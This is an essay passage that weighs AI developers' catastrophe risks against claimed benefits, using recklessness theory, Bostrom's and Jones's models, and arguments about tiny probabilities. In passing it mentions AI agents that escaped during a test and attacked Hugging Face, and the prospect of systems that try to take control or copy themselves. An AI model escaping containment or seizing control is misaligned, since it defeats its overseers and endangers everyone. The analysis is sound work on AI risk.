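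Anthropic's most damaging decision may be its removal, in February 2026, of a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One of the more convincing signs that a developer has regard for others is that it says in advance what would make it stop. Withdrawing such a promise as the danger comes closer is a bad sign, even though Anthropic did so openly instead of quietly breaking it.

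Anthropic says that stopping alone would slow a careful company while others carried on. It told investors in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. Mowshowitz interprets the document to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. This may be a reasonable policy if a less careful company really would take the lead. It also means Anthropic's own view of the danger no longer determines whether it stops.

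The share of its resources a company gives to safety is another measure of how seriously it takes the danger. In a sample week, Anthropic used 6% of its research computing power for safety. That sounds low for a company whose chief executive has spoken of a 25% chance of disaster, but the figure covers only one week, and some safety work needs far more thought than computing. CBS News reports that in late 2025 Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI, so safety's share of staff time may be quite different.

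It is more useful to consider what extra spending on safety would achieve. Suppose a developer believes that there is a 10% chance of everyone dying, and that moving another 6% of her research compute to safety would reduce it to 9.9%. That would prevent 8 million expected deaths but slow her research slightly. She would need a very good reason to refuse. She might believe that extra compute would achieve nothing because she is short of ideas or people, and if that were true, it would be a good reason. But if nobody yet has a clear plan for aligning superintelligent AI, as Hubinger says, the lack of ideas is also a reason to build it more slowly.

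### Knowing that something is dangerous without thinking how

Many people at an AI company presumably know in a general way that their work is dangerous but rarely think about what could go wrong. The law of recklessness fits them poorly. A teenager who drops stones from a motorway bridge may enjoy the danger without ever picturing a broken windscreen or a dead driver. He has not consciously disregarded a risk of death, but he is not merely inattentive either, since he knows that he is doing something dangerous.

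Before she wrote *Crime and Culpability* with Alexander, Ferzan called this state of mind "opaque recklessness". In *Opaque Recklessness* (2001), she argued that such people are culpable because they choose to do something they know is dangerous, and that the threat of punishment can deter them for the same reason. But she thought courts might treat them as ordinarily reckless even though the definition of recklessness did not cover them.

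Ferzan considered several ways to make the definition fit. A court could say that the teenager chose to risk harm, that the harm turned out to be death, and that he therefore chose to risk death. She rejected this because it attributes to him a thought he never had. A court could instead look for an earlier moment when he decided not to think about the danger. She doubted that people can will themselves to be unaware of a risk, and pointed out that the earlier decision might have been just as thoughtless. Duff's theory of practical indifference would easily count the teenager as reckless, but it bases blame on his attitude rather than his choice.

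Her own solution was a new category, in which the agent must consciously decide to do something dangerous and have a preconscious grasp of the specific risk, meaning roughly that he would think of it if he stopped to consider what he was doing. The teenager qualifies because, if someone on the bridge asked him what might happen, he would probably say straight away that a driver could die.

Opaque recklessness fits some AI developers better than ordinary recklessness or negligence. Coxon complained that people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. Suppose an engineer has heard his chief executive talk about extinction, knows that the July agents escaped, and goes back to work without connecting either fact to the model he is training. He is opaquely reckless if he could describe the danger when a friend asked about it, but not if he would honestly be puzzled by the question.

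The category is harder to apply when nobody knows how the harm would come about. Amodei told an interviewer in November 2025 that he worried "a lot about the unknowns" and agreed that his industry was running an experiment, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. He has thought about the risk at length and still can't name every way in which it could go wrong. That seems to be ordinary awareness. A man who stores unlabelled chemicals next to a school knows that they might kill someone, even if he has no idea whether they would burn, explode or leak. It would be strange to excuse him because he doesn't know the details, when that ignorance is one of the main reasons not to keep the chemicals there.

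### People who overestimate a risk

If recklessness depends only on what a person believes, people can also be reckless about dangers that do not exist. A man might be convinced that his mobile phone gives anyone sitting near him a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal tumour, but still make calls on crowded trains to pass the time. He is seriously culpable on Alexander and Ferzan's theory, perhaps more so than a drunk driver, although his phone harms nobody.

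The legal scholar Paul Robinson gives a more realistic example. A single father takes his children with him to a conference in Tel Aviv. He has seen television reports of fighting in Ramallah and wrongly assumes that it threatens Tel Aviv too. Robinson thinks most people would not want to convict the father of recklessly endangering his children, since he never put them in danger.

Requiring a real danger before calling anyone reckless would let people off because they were lucky. In the English case of *R v Parker*, a lodger set fire to a sofa in one half of a semi-detached house, and the neighbours in the other half turned out to be away. If he thought they might be at home, he is no less to blame than if they had been.

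A more plausible test requires the belief in the danger to be reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Parker would then count as reckless, because anybody would expect a house fire to endanger the people next door, but the man with the phone would not. The father's case would depend on how much he could be expected to know about the geography of Israel. Someone who unreasonably overestimates a risk could still be reckless if the risk would have been too high to accept even on a reasonable estimate.

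Alexander and Ferzan could reply that the man on the train has shown exactly what he thinks of his fellow passengers. This reply is strong on moral blame but weaker on punishment, because a state that prosecuted people for imaginary dangers would have to pry into their minds when nothing in their conduct suggested a crime.

The objection protects AI developers less than it might seem to. If LeCun is right that the chance of an AI takeover is practically zero, the worried developer has greatly overestimated the danger, but many well-informed people share her estimate, so it is hard to call it unreasonable. She would be more like Parker than like the man with the phone. Even if the highest reasonable estimate were 1 in 10,000, that would mean 800,000 expected deaths, and she would still need a strong reason to continue.

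### Why candour can count against a developer

If recklessness depends on what a developer believes, companies have an incentive to deny the risk. Suppose two developers build the same system with the same safeguards, but one publishes an estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other calls the idea science fiction. The first may be reckless under this test, with its published estimate as the best evidence against it, while the second has a defence. Most people would prefer AI companies to be like the first developer, at least in what they tell the public.

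Some of the difficulty is only in proving what a developer believed, which emails, internal test results and testimony from former staff may reveal. A developer who privately expects a 10% chance of catastrophe but publicly dismisses it is as reckless as one who admits it, and is also dishonest. If executives are as frightened in private as Coxon says, sounding calm in the press does not make them less culpable.

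A developer who sincerely denies the danger is a more troubling case. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, he is less culpable than one who acknowledges the danger and takes an unjustified risk anyway. A company that understood this might hire optimists, discourage its researchers from writing down estimates, and avoid tests that might produce alarming results. Doing this to stay ignorant would be culpable. But if the company did it for other reasons, such as keeping up morale, the theory might give no grounds for criticizing it.

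A risk estimate that a developer publishes today is excellent evidence of what she believes today, and ignoring it would mean judging her without the most relevant fact. We could still refuse to treat her warnings as proof of fault, much as American federal courts treat repairs. If a shopkeeper mends a broken step after a customer has fallen on it, the courts do not usually let the customer use the repair to prove that the shopkeeper was at fault, partly because this would discourage people from making repairs. The comparison is limited, though, because a repair is poor evidence of what the shopkeeper knew before the accident.

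It makes more sense to count candour in her favour as something she has done for other people. A warning gives governments time to act and lets employees decide whether to take part. That should reduce the blame she deserves, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. A driver whose brakes are failing helps pedestrians by sounding the horn, but he still owes them an explanation if he could have stopped at the last garage. Candour also benefits the developer, since according to The State of AI, Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted Coxon to the company.

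A developer who sincerely denies the risk should have to explain how he became so sure. After the 2023 statement and the discoveries of July 2026, nobody running a frontier AI company can say the question never came up. Critics should ask which tests and arguments persuaded him that the danger was negligible, and whether anyone without a stake in the answer has checked them. If he has nothing to show, he is in much the same position as the manufacturer that rushed its product to market without doing any research.

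## Whether the claimed benefits can justify the risk

A developer who admits that her work could cause a catastrophe can still argue that the benefits are worth the danger. The surgeon in the Model Penal Code's example could say the same of her dangerous operation, and she would be right, because her patient had no safer option. If he could have waited a year for a much safer operation, she would have needed a reason to operate now other than that surgery could save his life, since the later operation could have saved it too.

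### What the developers promise

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI might cure cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and the major infectious diseases, and called it a "powerful lever for economic growth", according to LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests in filing*. Boston 25 News reports that the founders wrote in an accompanying letter that to build AI is to "harness cognition itself", so it can do both good and harm. We cannot cure Alzheimer's largely because nobody has worked out how, and a machine that could do the work of thousands of excellent scientists might solve many such problems at once.

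In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In "The Adolescence of Technology", he repeated his hopes for medicine, economic development and peace before turning to the dangers. Altman has been less specific. He wrote in 2024 that everyone's life could become better than anyone's is now. In December 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail, he said that AI would "transform the trajectory of human history".

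AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics and war. Häggström explains that Aaronson accepts a 2% risk of extinction from AI because he thinks so much else could wipe us out. Anthropic contends that only AI can confront some of the threats that AI poses, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. That is a benefit if the threats come from somebody else's AI, but a developer cannot claim credit for protecting people from a danger that she created.

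The case for accepting the risk is strongest when it starts from the people who will die if nobody builds advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. Someone playing Russian roulette can put the gun down and be safe, whereas everyone now alive will die of something if nothing changes. On this view, people who want to stop AI development also bear responsibility for the deaths it could have prevented.

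### How much of a benefit counts

Suppose a company expects its next system to cure a cancer that kills 500,000 people a year. Over 50 years, it could claim to save 25 million lives. If the chance of success is 50%, the expected number is 12.5 million. If university scientists using safer, specialized software would find the same cure four years later, the system saves only those four years, or 1 million expected lives. And if a rival company would find the cure one year later, this company's contribution falls to 250,000.

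The company's claimed benefit was a hundred times too large, although everything it said about the cancer was true. The same corrections apply to the risk. A company that adds little benefit because competitors are close behind may also add little to the total risk, unless it leads them to develop AI faster.

Whether a benefit justifies the risk usually depends most on the alternatives. If people can still get the benefit later by a safer route, it justifies only as much risk as avoiding the delay is worth. Hardly anyone who wants developers to slow down is proposing that advanced AI never be built, yet developers tend to compare it with a world that never has it.

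### The price of a year's delay

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, which is more than Anthropic promised its investors, delaying it by a year would lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the population. The delay would still be worth it for people now alive if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

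Delaying a year for safety work would lead to about 60 million expected deaths. If the work would reduce the worried developer's 10% risk to 9%, it would prevent 80 million expected deaths, so she should wait. If it would only reduce the risk to 9.8%, it would prevent 16 million, so she should go ahead, at least if these are the only considerations.

The same calculation counts against very long delays. At the present death rate, more than 10% of the people now alive would die within about 14 years. If AI would end death, waiting longer than that would lead to more deaths among them than it prevented, even if it removed the whole 10% risk. A permanent ban would be even worse for them. But a developer cannot use the case against a permanent ban to argue against waiting a year.

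The break-even figure changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would end all death | 0.75 percentage points |
| AI has a 50% chance of ending all death | About 0.38 points |
| AI would give ten more years to each person who would have died, and we count years of life | About 0.15 points |
| Only humanity's survival matters, and other dangers carry a 5% chance of extinction per century | About 0.05 points |
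| AI would end all death, but the delay itself adds 1 point of risk | 1.75 points |

Counting years of life instead of lives favours delay if AI's benefits are ordinary cures. Most people who die in a given year are old, and curing one disease might give them ten more years before something else killed them, whereas extinction would take about 50 years from the average person. But if AI could make people young again, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many years as a child. A year's delay would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to be justified, the same as when counting lives.

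Cures would take years to reach everyone, but that does not much reduce the harm of delay. If the cures arrive in stages, a year's delay moves every stage back by a year.

Counting future generations strongly favours delay. They can still have the cures AI brings if it comes later, but they will never exist if it kills everybody. If only humanity's survival matters, the reason not to wait is that something else might destroy us first, which can still justify some risk. Binder (2021) modelled this choice in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people should accept more risk than that, which is worrying if they are the ones deciding.

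The strongest argument for the developers is that delay may itself be dangerous. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into military programmes. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a more dangerous leap afterwards. A temporary ban might become permanent. He is more favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he notes that the leading companies are at most a few months ahead.

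Delay can also reduce the danger without making the system any safer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a fatal flaw, and that a year of testing would reveal the flaw half the time. Waiting for the results cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, but only if the developer is prepared to shelve a system that fails.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, it increases life expectancy when:

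(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

If AI would greatly extend the average life, launching it would raise life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%. Both limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever, so they do not show that launching now is better than launching next year.

Bostrom therefore built a second model, in which safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 8.1 months. If it starts at 50%, the best time is after 9.4 years. The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

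The best waiting time in this model is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match his figure of 40 remaining years. That is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year, and it makes waiting look much worse. Suppose the worried developer's 10% risk would fall by a tenth each year. The drop in the first year is about 1 percentage point, too little to make up for a 2.5% death rate, so under the formula she should launch immediately. With a death rate of 0.75%, under the same formula she should wait 4.8 years, by which time the risk would be 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, lowering the death rate from 2.5%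 to 0.75% raises the best wait from 8.1 months to 11.4 years.

Neither death rate is right for every delay. A constant rate of 0.75% would give people an average of 133 more years, which is absurd. The death rate of those now alive will rise as they age, so the 11.4 years is probably too long. But over the next few years the rate will be much closer to 0.75% than to 2.5%, and few people at the companies are considering a longer delay than that.

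Bostrom's other changes matter less. When a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, giving each future year 3% less weight than the year before lengthens the best wait from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after AI would also be twice as good, immediate launch is best. If extra years also become less valuable to people who already have many, the best wait is 1.1 years.

Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He recommends moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing before releasing it widely, often for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", according to the Cyprus Mail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. If Brockman was right, OpenAI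 had reached the point where Bostrom recommends slowing down.

The advice to move quickly until the system is built is less convincing. In Bostrom's model, the system can cause a catastrophe only when somebody launches it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during a test. If a system can escape before its release, hurrying to build it is dangerous too.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In 2003, when he considered everyone who might ever live, he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the online discussion of the newer paper, one critic complained that the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems, but that people would still quote it in support of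 going faster. Bostrom replied that complicated ethical questions may have to be studied one part at a time. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The critics are right that people will misuse the 97% figure, but the paper's later models show why it is a poor guide to when to launch.

### Jones on income and extinction

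In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) studies how much danger higher incomes could justify. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at $250,000, about six times an average person's annual consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each extra dollar. In his model, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10% growth rate is ten times the 1% risk.

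How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

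In a second model, people take the whole risk at once. If each doubling of income again adds half as much to well-being as the last, even infinite income would make life only one-sixth better than it is on an average American income today. That would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7, or about 14%. But incomes would grow by 2% a year without AI, and accounting for that growth halves the limit to about 7%.

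Longer lives justify much more risk. If the AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 29%. Jones explains that saving lives and risking extinction are "in the same units", so the gain does not shrink the way the value of extra income does.

When Jones gives much more weight to the future, infinite income alone justifies a risk of only 3%, but infinite income with longer lives justifies more than 90%. The second figure is so much higher because longer lives would benefit every future generation too. However, Jones is comparing AI with no AI, and if people waited ten years to build it, almost all of those generations would still have the longer lives. Their interests therefore favor building AI eventually, and favor even more strongly not destroying the world by building it too soon.

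Jones accepts that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to pauses in a post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*. Houlden later found an error in the code and reported that the corrected version recommended a pause in some cases where the original had not. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on any of these calculations.

Spending more on safety may also be better than either stopping or carrying on as before. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) compares the danger with Covid-19, which the United States gave up a great deal of economic activity to contain. He argues that even people who care only about themselves should want much more spent on making AI safe. A developer who has not taken cheap opportunities to reduce the danger cannot justify all of that danger by pointing to the benefits.

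### Lives and incomes on one scale

Economists put a dollar value on a life by looking at how much extra pay people want for taking small risks. If workers want about $10,000 more a year for a job with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of death, this method gives a value of $10 million per life. That figure is useful for deciding whether to install a crash barrier, but it does not imply that the same workers would take a 10% chance of death for $1 million. Nobody would accept certain death for $10 million, because they could never spend it. The method is least reliable for risks as large as those Amodei and Hubinger have mentioned.

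Jones's method can deal with large risks, but its answers depend on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. For an AI that only raises growth to 10%, the acceptable risk ranges from 35% to 2% across the rates he considers. He also points out that poor people have more to gain from extra income and may reasonably accept more danger to get it, so no single figure could express everyone's interests.

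Some philosophers would exclude most income gains when weighing benefits against the risk of deaths. On Scanlon's view, making billions of comfortable people a little more comfortable may not outweigh a single death. Growth in very poor countries is different, because poverty kills people. It seems reasonable to give most weight to growth that prevents deaths and severe suffering, and to treat the rest as a much weaker reason for risking lives.

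It is easier to weigh deaths against deaths, but this also leaves out the difference between killing people and failing to save them. Most people think killing is worse, which is why a doctor may not kill one healthy man to give his organs to five patients. A developer whose system destroys humanity has killed people, while one who waits a year has failed to save people from disease. If killing is twice as bad, a year's delay is justified if it reduces the risk by about 0.38 percentage points, rather than 0.75.

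Jones also notes that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people would consider the chance of extinction much worse. After 800 million deaths, the survivors could mourn, rebuild and have children, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. Counting only expected deaths therefore favors developers, and a developer who can't justify the risk even on that measure has a very weak case.

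### Evidence that would change the answer

Medical statistics would provide the best evidence about benefits. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach people around the world. If AI-designed drugs began to cut deaths from a major disease within a few years, developers could estimate how many additional deaths would result from a month's delay, instead of citing the total number of people who die.

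It would also help to know how much medicine can gain from safer kinds of AI. Biologists already use specialized systems to predict the shapes of proteins, and these systems do not browse the internet or break into computers. Governments could give such projects far more money and computing power and see what they discover. If these projects produced most of the promised cures, only the remaining cures, and any time saved, would count in favour of a more dangerous system.

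The hardest thing to measure is how much a delay would reduce the danger. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft's AI division and xAI all called for slower development, according to the Cyprus Mail, so they apparently thought extra time would help. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' unpublished test results could estimate the risk at the start and end of a pause, using the same methods each time. They should also look for signs that work had moved somewhere less safe. If a year's pause lowered their estimate from 10% to 7%, refusing another would be very hard to justify unless they expected the next year to achieve much less. If it lowered the estimate only to 9.9%, the developers would have a much better case for going ahead. A developer who says now that the world cannot wait should publish how much safer she thinks another year would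 make her system, and how many people she thinks would die because of the delay.

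## Very small probabilities of very large harms

Suppose a developer rejects the 10% figure but admits that the chance of catastrophe might be one in a million. People ignore chances that small every day. Whether she may ignore this one depends on whether recklessness requires a minimum probability of harm, and on whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm.

### Whether the risk must be substantial

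The Model Penal Code requires awareness of a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. Simons points out that "substantial" could mean a fixed threshold, say 5%, regardless of the harm or the reason for risking it. Or it could mean a sliding scale, so that a 1% chance of killing someone counts as substantial while a lesser injury would require a 10% chance.

The drafters' commentary mostly suggests a threshold, but one footnote says that smaller risks might be enough if there is "no pretense of any justification" for taking them. Colorado's Supreme Court preferred a sliding scale in *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a skier who crashed into another man and killed him. The court held that courts must consider the size of the possible harm as well as its probability, and that a risk can be substantial even if the harm will probably not happen.

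A probability threshold that ignored the size of the harm would be useless for judging catastrophic risks. If the threshold were 5%, a developer who believed that her system had a 4% chance of killing everyone would not count as reckless, even though that chance amounts to 320 million expected deaths.

Alexander and Ferzan go further than the Colorado court and drop the separate requirement that a risk be substantial, because judging whether a risk is justifiable already involves considering its size. Alexander imagines a Russian roulette machine that has only an extremely low chance of killing its unwilling victim. Someone who switches it on for fun has no justification for imposing even that risk, so it is hard to see why the low odds should clear him of recklessness.

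The usual argument for a threshold is that it avoids condemning people for the trivial risks they take all day. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, considers a man whose toaster has perhaps a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. Nobody thinks he wrongs her by making toast. But he doesn't need a threshold to pass Alexander and Ferzan's test. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is equivalent to a loss of one cent, and a slice of toast is worth more than that.

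Alexander and Ferzan's theory has more trouble with people who get almost nothing out of what they do. Deborah drives carefully but barely enjoys it, and they think it is a close question whether she is justified in driving. Simons thinks she is, because other people on the road would not object. He gives the more extreme case of a rich man who hands out thousands of plane tickets, hoping that some of the passengers will crash. The planes are as safe as any others, so the passengers would welcome the tickets, and Simons thinks the gifts might well be justified despite the motive.

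Thresholds also have strange implications. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. In one of Smith's examples, a man chooses at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, then spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping person. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, so the risk is below the threshold. Smith thinks we could still use force to stop him, and punish him if he had no good reason or excuse.

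Smith takes another example from the philosopher David McCarthy, about a man with toxic waste to dump. If the man uses the pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exposed to a harmful dose. If he uses the river, each of the million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold for an acceptable risk to each person lay between these figures, he could use the river but not the pond, even though the chance that somebody downstream is harmed is over 60% if the risks are independent. An AI developer can put 8 billion people at risk, so a threshold for each person's risk would excuse her when she endangers the most people.

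Smith's explanation of why the revolver is worse than the toaster depends on how normal the harm would be. If a toaster burns down a house, the fire needs a special explanation, such as a faulty wire. If the revolver fires, it has worked normally and the victim was unlucky. An AI catastrophe might be closer to the revolver. If developers cannot check what goals their training produces, a system with dangerous goals would not need a special explanation.

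### A one-in-a-million chance for 8 billion people

If releasing an AI model carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. If each life is valued at $10 million, the release would need to bring benefits worth more than $80 billion to outweigh those deaths.

An AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone exposes each person to the same risk as a food additive that gives each of the world's 8 billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. The additive would almost certainly kill about 8,000 people, and no regulator would call that danger negligible. Although the model would almost certainly kill nobody, each person has at least as good a reason to object to it, because their own risk is the same.

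A 10⁻³⁰ probability of catastrophe is different, because even if a developer took that risk once a second for the entire age of the universe, the expected number of deaths would still be far below one. Häggström thinks he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street, since small events occasionally have vast consequences. For example, a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War.

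He therefore puts the limit of acceptable risk somewhere above 10⁻³⁰, but he does not claim that one in a million must exceed it. He would give the 8,000 expected deaths very serious weight, but he would not call the release wrong on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about whether multiplying tiny probabilities by huge outcomes is valid.

### When tiny chances decide everything

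The disagreement becomes serious when the possible harm is so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of it matters. One of Bostrom's more cautious estimates is that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth. If we count all of them, and not only people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Some of his other estimates, which assume that people settle distant galaxies or live as computer software, are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Taking these sums literally would make even ordinary activities hard to justify.

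If tiny probabilities count in full, expected-value calculations favour whichever side imagines the largest outcome, and that is not always the side of caution. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that launching her system tomorrow will lead to 10⁵⁰ happy lives that would otherwise never exist. The expected gain is 10³⁰ lives, so by this reasoning she should launch even if she is almost sure that doing so will kill everyone now alive.

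Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects faces at least one difficulty of this kind. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only a thousandth, so each looks worth accepting. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

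Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends all these exchanges, a technical sense that has nothing to do with blame. Under such a theory, we should give up any sure good for a tiny chance of something good enough. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Francis compares this to borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark named "Killer Clive" to help pay for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

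A theory is timid if it implies that the exchanges should stop at some point. On such a theory, it is sometimes right to turn down an enormously better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk, like a person who goes without something she needs because a car might hit her on the way to the shops. The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that an option which beats a second one must also beat anything the second one beats. Someone who accepts this may have no best ticket to choose, and the devil could charge her a small fee for each exchange while leading her back to the ticket she started with.

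Most people will probably find timidity the least bad of these. One version puts a ceiling on how much value or harm can count. A ceiling could stop 10⁵⁰ imaginary lives from dominating every decision while leaving 8 billion real ones well below it. But very large harms near the ceiling would count almost equally, so a disaster might be rated only slightly less bad than one a thousand times worse.

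Another version ignores probabilities below some threshold. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends this against the devil's offers by discounting twice, and assumes that the change in probability in each exchange also falls below the threshold. But together, the 50,000 changes reduced a certainty to a probability near zero. A company that ignored every small increase in danger could undo its safety record in the same way.

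In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney proposes a weaker rule: reject an option only if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome at least that good, and for some level a higher chance. For people who are already very uncertain how much good and bad there is in the world, this rule usually agrees with expected value in ordinary choices. It agrees much less often when everything depends on a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff, so it usually permits them to decline such gambles. But it also permits them to accept, which makes it a poor basis for blaming anyone in such cases.

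The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would set formal decision theory aside when it gives absurd answers. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that the theory fails when values are huge, and that people got by without it for most of history. This is sensible advice about the devil's tickets. It would be more worrying if a developer followed it, because she could decide that the theory had failed whenever it implied that she should stop.

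Little of this matters for the risks that AI developers have mentioned. Surgeons and insurers routinely deal with probabilities of 10% or 1%. Regulators deal with much smaller ones, and American rules for cleaning up toxic waste take a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as their starting point. A developer cannot dismiss risks of this size by mentioning Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

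### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the chance of extinction that he would accept from AI, is 2%, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths. He was talking about AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns that the figure means something very different if a company applies it to each new model.

If every release carries an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance that at least one of n releases kills everyone is:

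1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each release independently carries a 2% risk of very large harm, the cumulative risk is 18% after ten releases, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. To keep the total for 35 releases within 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. Several companies each releasing a few major models a year would soon reach 35 releases. The 2% limit also applies to the companies' combined risk. If five of them each used up the full 2%, the total would be nearly 10%.

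The assumption of independence is doubtful, and dropping it could help the developers' case. The danger may depend mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods can ever produce a system that tries to take control. Every harmless release would then be some evidence that the next will be harmless, and in the extreme case the total risk would stay at 2% however many models were released. But each new model is usually more capable than the last. A method that worked on a system too weak to escape may fail on one that can escape, so a run of safe releases is less reassuring than it would be for a car or a drug that stays the same.

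Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present danger, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

### The first atomic bomb

The best-known precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Before the Trinity test in July 1945, some of its physicists wondered whether the explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not, and three of the physicists studied the question more closely. According to Häggström, they concluded in their report that ignition was very unlikely, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. The report is dated 1946, after the test, so it is an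 imperfect guide to what the physicists had written down when they went ahead.

If blame depends on what people believed at the time, the Trinity test may have been reckless even though we now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, had told her he would have called off the work if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, insisted that ignition had never been a real possibility. Bethe was not reckless if he believed this in 1945 and had the calculations to support it. But if Compton believed that the risk was close to his limit, he needed a very good reason to continue, and Germany's surrender in May had ended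 the fear of a German bomb.

AI developers are in a weaker position than Bethe, who could estimate how much heat burning nitrogen would produce and how fast the air would lose it. Nobody has a similar calculation for whether an AI system will turn against people. Häggström compares the Trinity report with the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risks needed further research, and it released the model anyway.

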